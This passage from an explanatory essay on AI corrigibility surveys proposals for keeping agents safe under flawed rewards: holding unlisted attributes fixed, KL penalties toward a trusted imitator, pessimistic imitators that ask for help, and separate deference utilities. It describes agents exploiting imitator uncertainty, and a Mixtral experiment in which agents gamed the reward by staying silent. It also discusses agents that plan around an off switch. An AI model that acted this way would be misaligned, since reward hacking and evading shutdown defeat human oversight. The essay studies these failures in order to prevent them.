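A third policy is to leave everything outside the reward function as it was. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot holds the missing attributes at their starting values, and the proxy matches the person's utility at those values, then every gain in the proxy is also a gain in the person's utility. In the example with the two distances, holding the distance from the chest fixed would prevent the harm. This policy is difficult to carry out because the robot has to hold fixed a large set of things that nobody has listed.

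Another option is to update the proxy often. If the robot never wastes resources and the person keeps giving it a proxy containing the attributes they care about most at that moment, each small step improves matters, as long as the robot doesn't change things faster than the person can react. If the robot also holds the other attributes steady, and the person chooses the most and least important attributes for each new proxy, the result is eventually the best possible state. This works when a proxy can't hold every attribute at once but the person can put any given one into it. It doesn't help if the robot can't measure an attribute at all, though the person can still switch the robot off.

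### Staying close to a trusted person

A designer can penalise a system for departing from the behaviour of trusted people, instead of listing what it should leave alone. Developers of language models do something similar with the KL penalty in RLHF. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues showed in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that such a penalty can fail if the system stays close to a Bayesian imitator of a trusted person instead of to the person.

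An imitator that has never seen a situation can't be sure what the person would do in it. Suppose the person would never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of one in 1,000. An agent that always takes the action has a KL divergence of ln(1,000), or about 6.9 nats, from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the person. A limit of 10 nats on divergence from the imitator would therefore allow the agent to do something the person would never do.

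Their main theorem concerns an imitator with a simplicity prior over all computable hypotheses about the person. For each hypothesis, the class also contains a twin that predicts the same behaviour until some unprecedented event occurs, and then predicts that the person will maximise the agent's reward. The twin takes more bits to write down, so it has a smaller prior. But because the two make identical predictions until the event occurs, no amount of data from before it changes the ratio of their probabilities.

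If the twin needs 100 extra bits, its prior is about 10<sup>30</sup> times smaller, and anyone sampling from the imitator would never see the twin's behaviour. But the divergence depends on the logarithm of the probability, so an agent that adopts this behaviour after the event adds at most about 100 bits, or 69 nats, of divergence over its lifetime. If its divergence limit is higher than that, it can pursue nearly the maximum reward, and with an imperfect reward function the result may be very bad. More training data helps very little, because simple, unprecedented events keep occurring.

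Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher, and its reward was how positive another model scored a simulated student's replies to be. The researchers limited the agent's total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. The agents learned to stay silent much of the time, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came early, when the agent switched to silence, and staying silent afterwards added little. Another language model judged the original Mixtral to be the better teacher in 85 percent of comparisons with the 10-nat agents and 89 percent with the 20-nat agents.

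The experiment supports only part of the theory. The theorem's harmful policies are simple because they maximise reward, whereas silence was well rewarded but simple for other reasons. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that nobody can build the idealised imitator in the theorem.

### How far open-mindedness is the cause

The failure can occur without Cromwell's rule. The proof requires the imitator to give every twin a positive prior, so it would not apply to an imitator that excluded them all. But agents also exploited Mixtral, which has no explicit prior over every program. The imitator only has to give some probability to things the person would never do, as nearly any imperfect imitator does. The agent also needs a flawed reward function, a generous limit and enough skill to find a way to exploit the imitator.

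Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the broad class but changing how the imitator uses it. Their pessimistic imitator keeps a set of leading hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose two hypotheses remain, one giving actions A and B probabilities of 90 and 10 percent, and the other 60 and 40. The imitator takes A with probability 60 percent and B with probability 10 percent, and asks for help the remaining 30 percent of the time. If the true hypothesis is in the set and gives an action zero probability, so does the imitator, and an agent with any finite limit on its divergence from the imitator cannot take that action.

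The system keeps a hypothesis in its set if the hypothesis's posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the more probable hypotheses. To keep the true hypothesis in the set forever with 99 percent probability, α must be below one hundredth of that hypothesis's prior. If the prior is one in a million, α must be below one in 100 million, which keeps many other hypotheses in the set and leads to more requests for help. If the true hypothesis has a prior of zero, no α can guarantee that it stays in the set.

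Open-mindedness contributes to the failure, but the remedy also depends on it. The harm comes from treating a small average probability as permission to act. Nobody has yet found a practical way to build the pessimistic imitator, so we don't know how often it would have to ask for help in a kitchen.

### Placing deference outside the learned reward

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) separates deference from the task by giving the agent five utilities: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The agent adds these up with weights that make waiting more important than anything it could gain from the other four.

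Suppose the task utility lies between −10 and 10, and the weights, in the same order, are 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1. Acting without approval changes the first utility from +1 to −1, which lowers the weighted total by 146. The last three utilities can add at most 84 + 41 + 20, or 145. The agent therefore waits, even if its task utility leaves out the person's chest and rates the short cut very highly. Unlike the agent in the off-switch game, it doesn't need to think the short cut might be harmful in order to wait.

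The person then has to notice the harm. Nayebi proves that the person benefits on average if switching off is not harmful on average and they say no whenever the action is worse than switching off, given what they can see. Someone at their desk can easily see where a cup is going but may miss a problem in a thousand lines of code they are asked to approve. Approving every action also takes time.

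The separate utilities may also contain errors if the agent learns them. For a single decision, Nayebi bounds the probability of a violation by a constant times the total error. The extension to many steps needs a stricter condition than its description suggests: each safety margin must exceed 2Wγ/(1 − γ). Here W is the largest total score available in one step, and γ is how much a reward one step ahead counts compared with one now. The smallest margin is always below W/4, so the condition can hold only if γ is less than 1/9. The proof therefore covers only agents that hardly plan ahead, and agents that plan further are the most likely to find a way around an off switch.

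Exclusion can still happen after separation. A learned signal for "stop" could omit a shout, a gesture or a push, just as the reward omitted the chest. But it is far easier for a designer to list and test the ways people say stop than to list and test everything they value.

| Policy | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Wait because the reward is uncertain | Enough prior probability that the action is harmful | The true values have a prior of zero or close to it |
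| Stop and ask | A trigger outside the learned reward | A stand-in explains the behaviour, or stopping is dangerous |
| Don't learn from unexplained input | A test of whether the input fits any hypothesis | The robot ignores it as an order too |
| Hold everything else steady | A way to measure everything else | The value depends on something unrecorded |
| Stay close to a trusted person | An imitator that asks for help when uncertain | It averages its hypotheses, and the optimiser is strong |
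| Put deference first | A reliable stop signal and an attentive person | The person misses the harm, or the agent avoids the signal |

A cup robot can use several of these at once. When someone pushes its arm, it should yield immediately, through a separate controller that doesn't use the reward function. If no hypothesis explains the push, the robot should leave its weights unchanged, put the cup down somewhere stable and ask what was wrong. It should record the push even when a hypothesis does explain it, because that explanation may be a proxy for the real reason.
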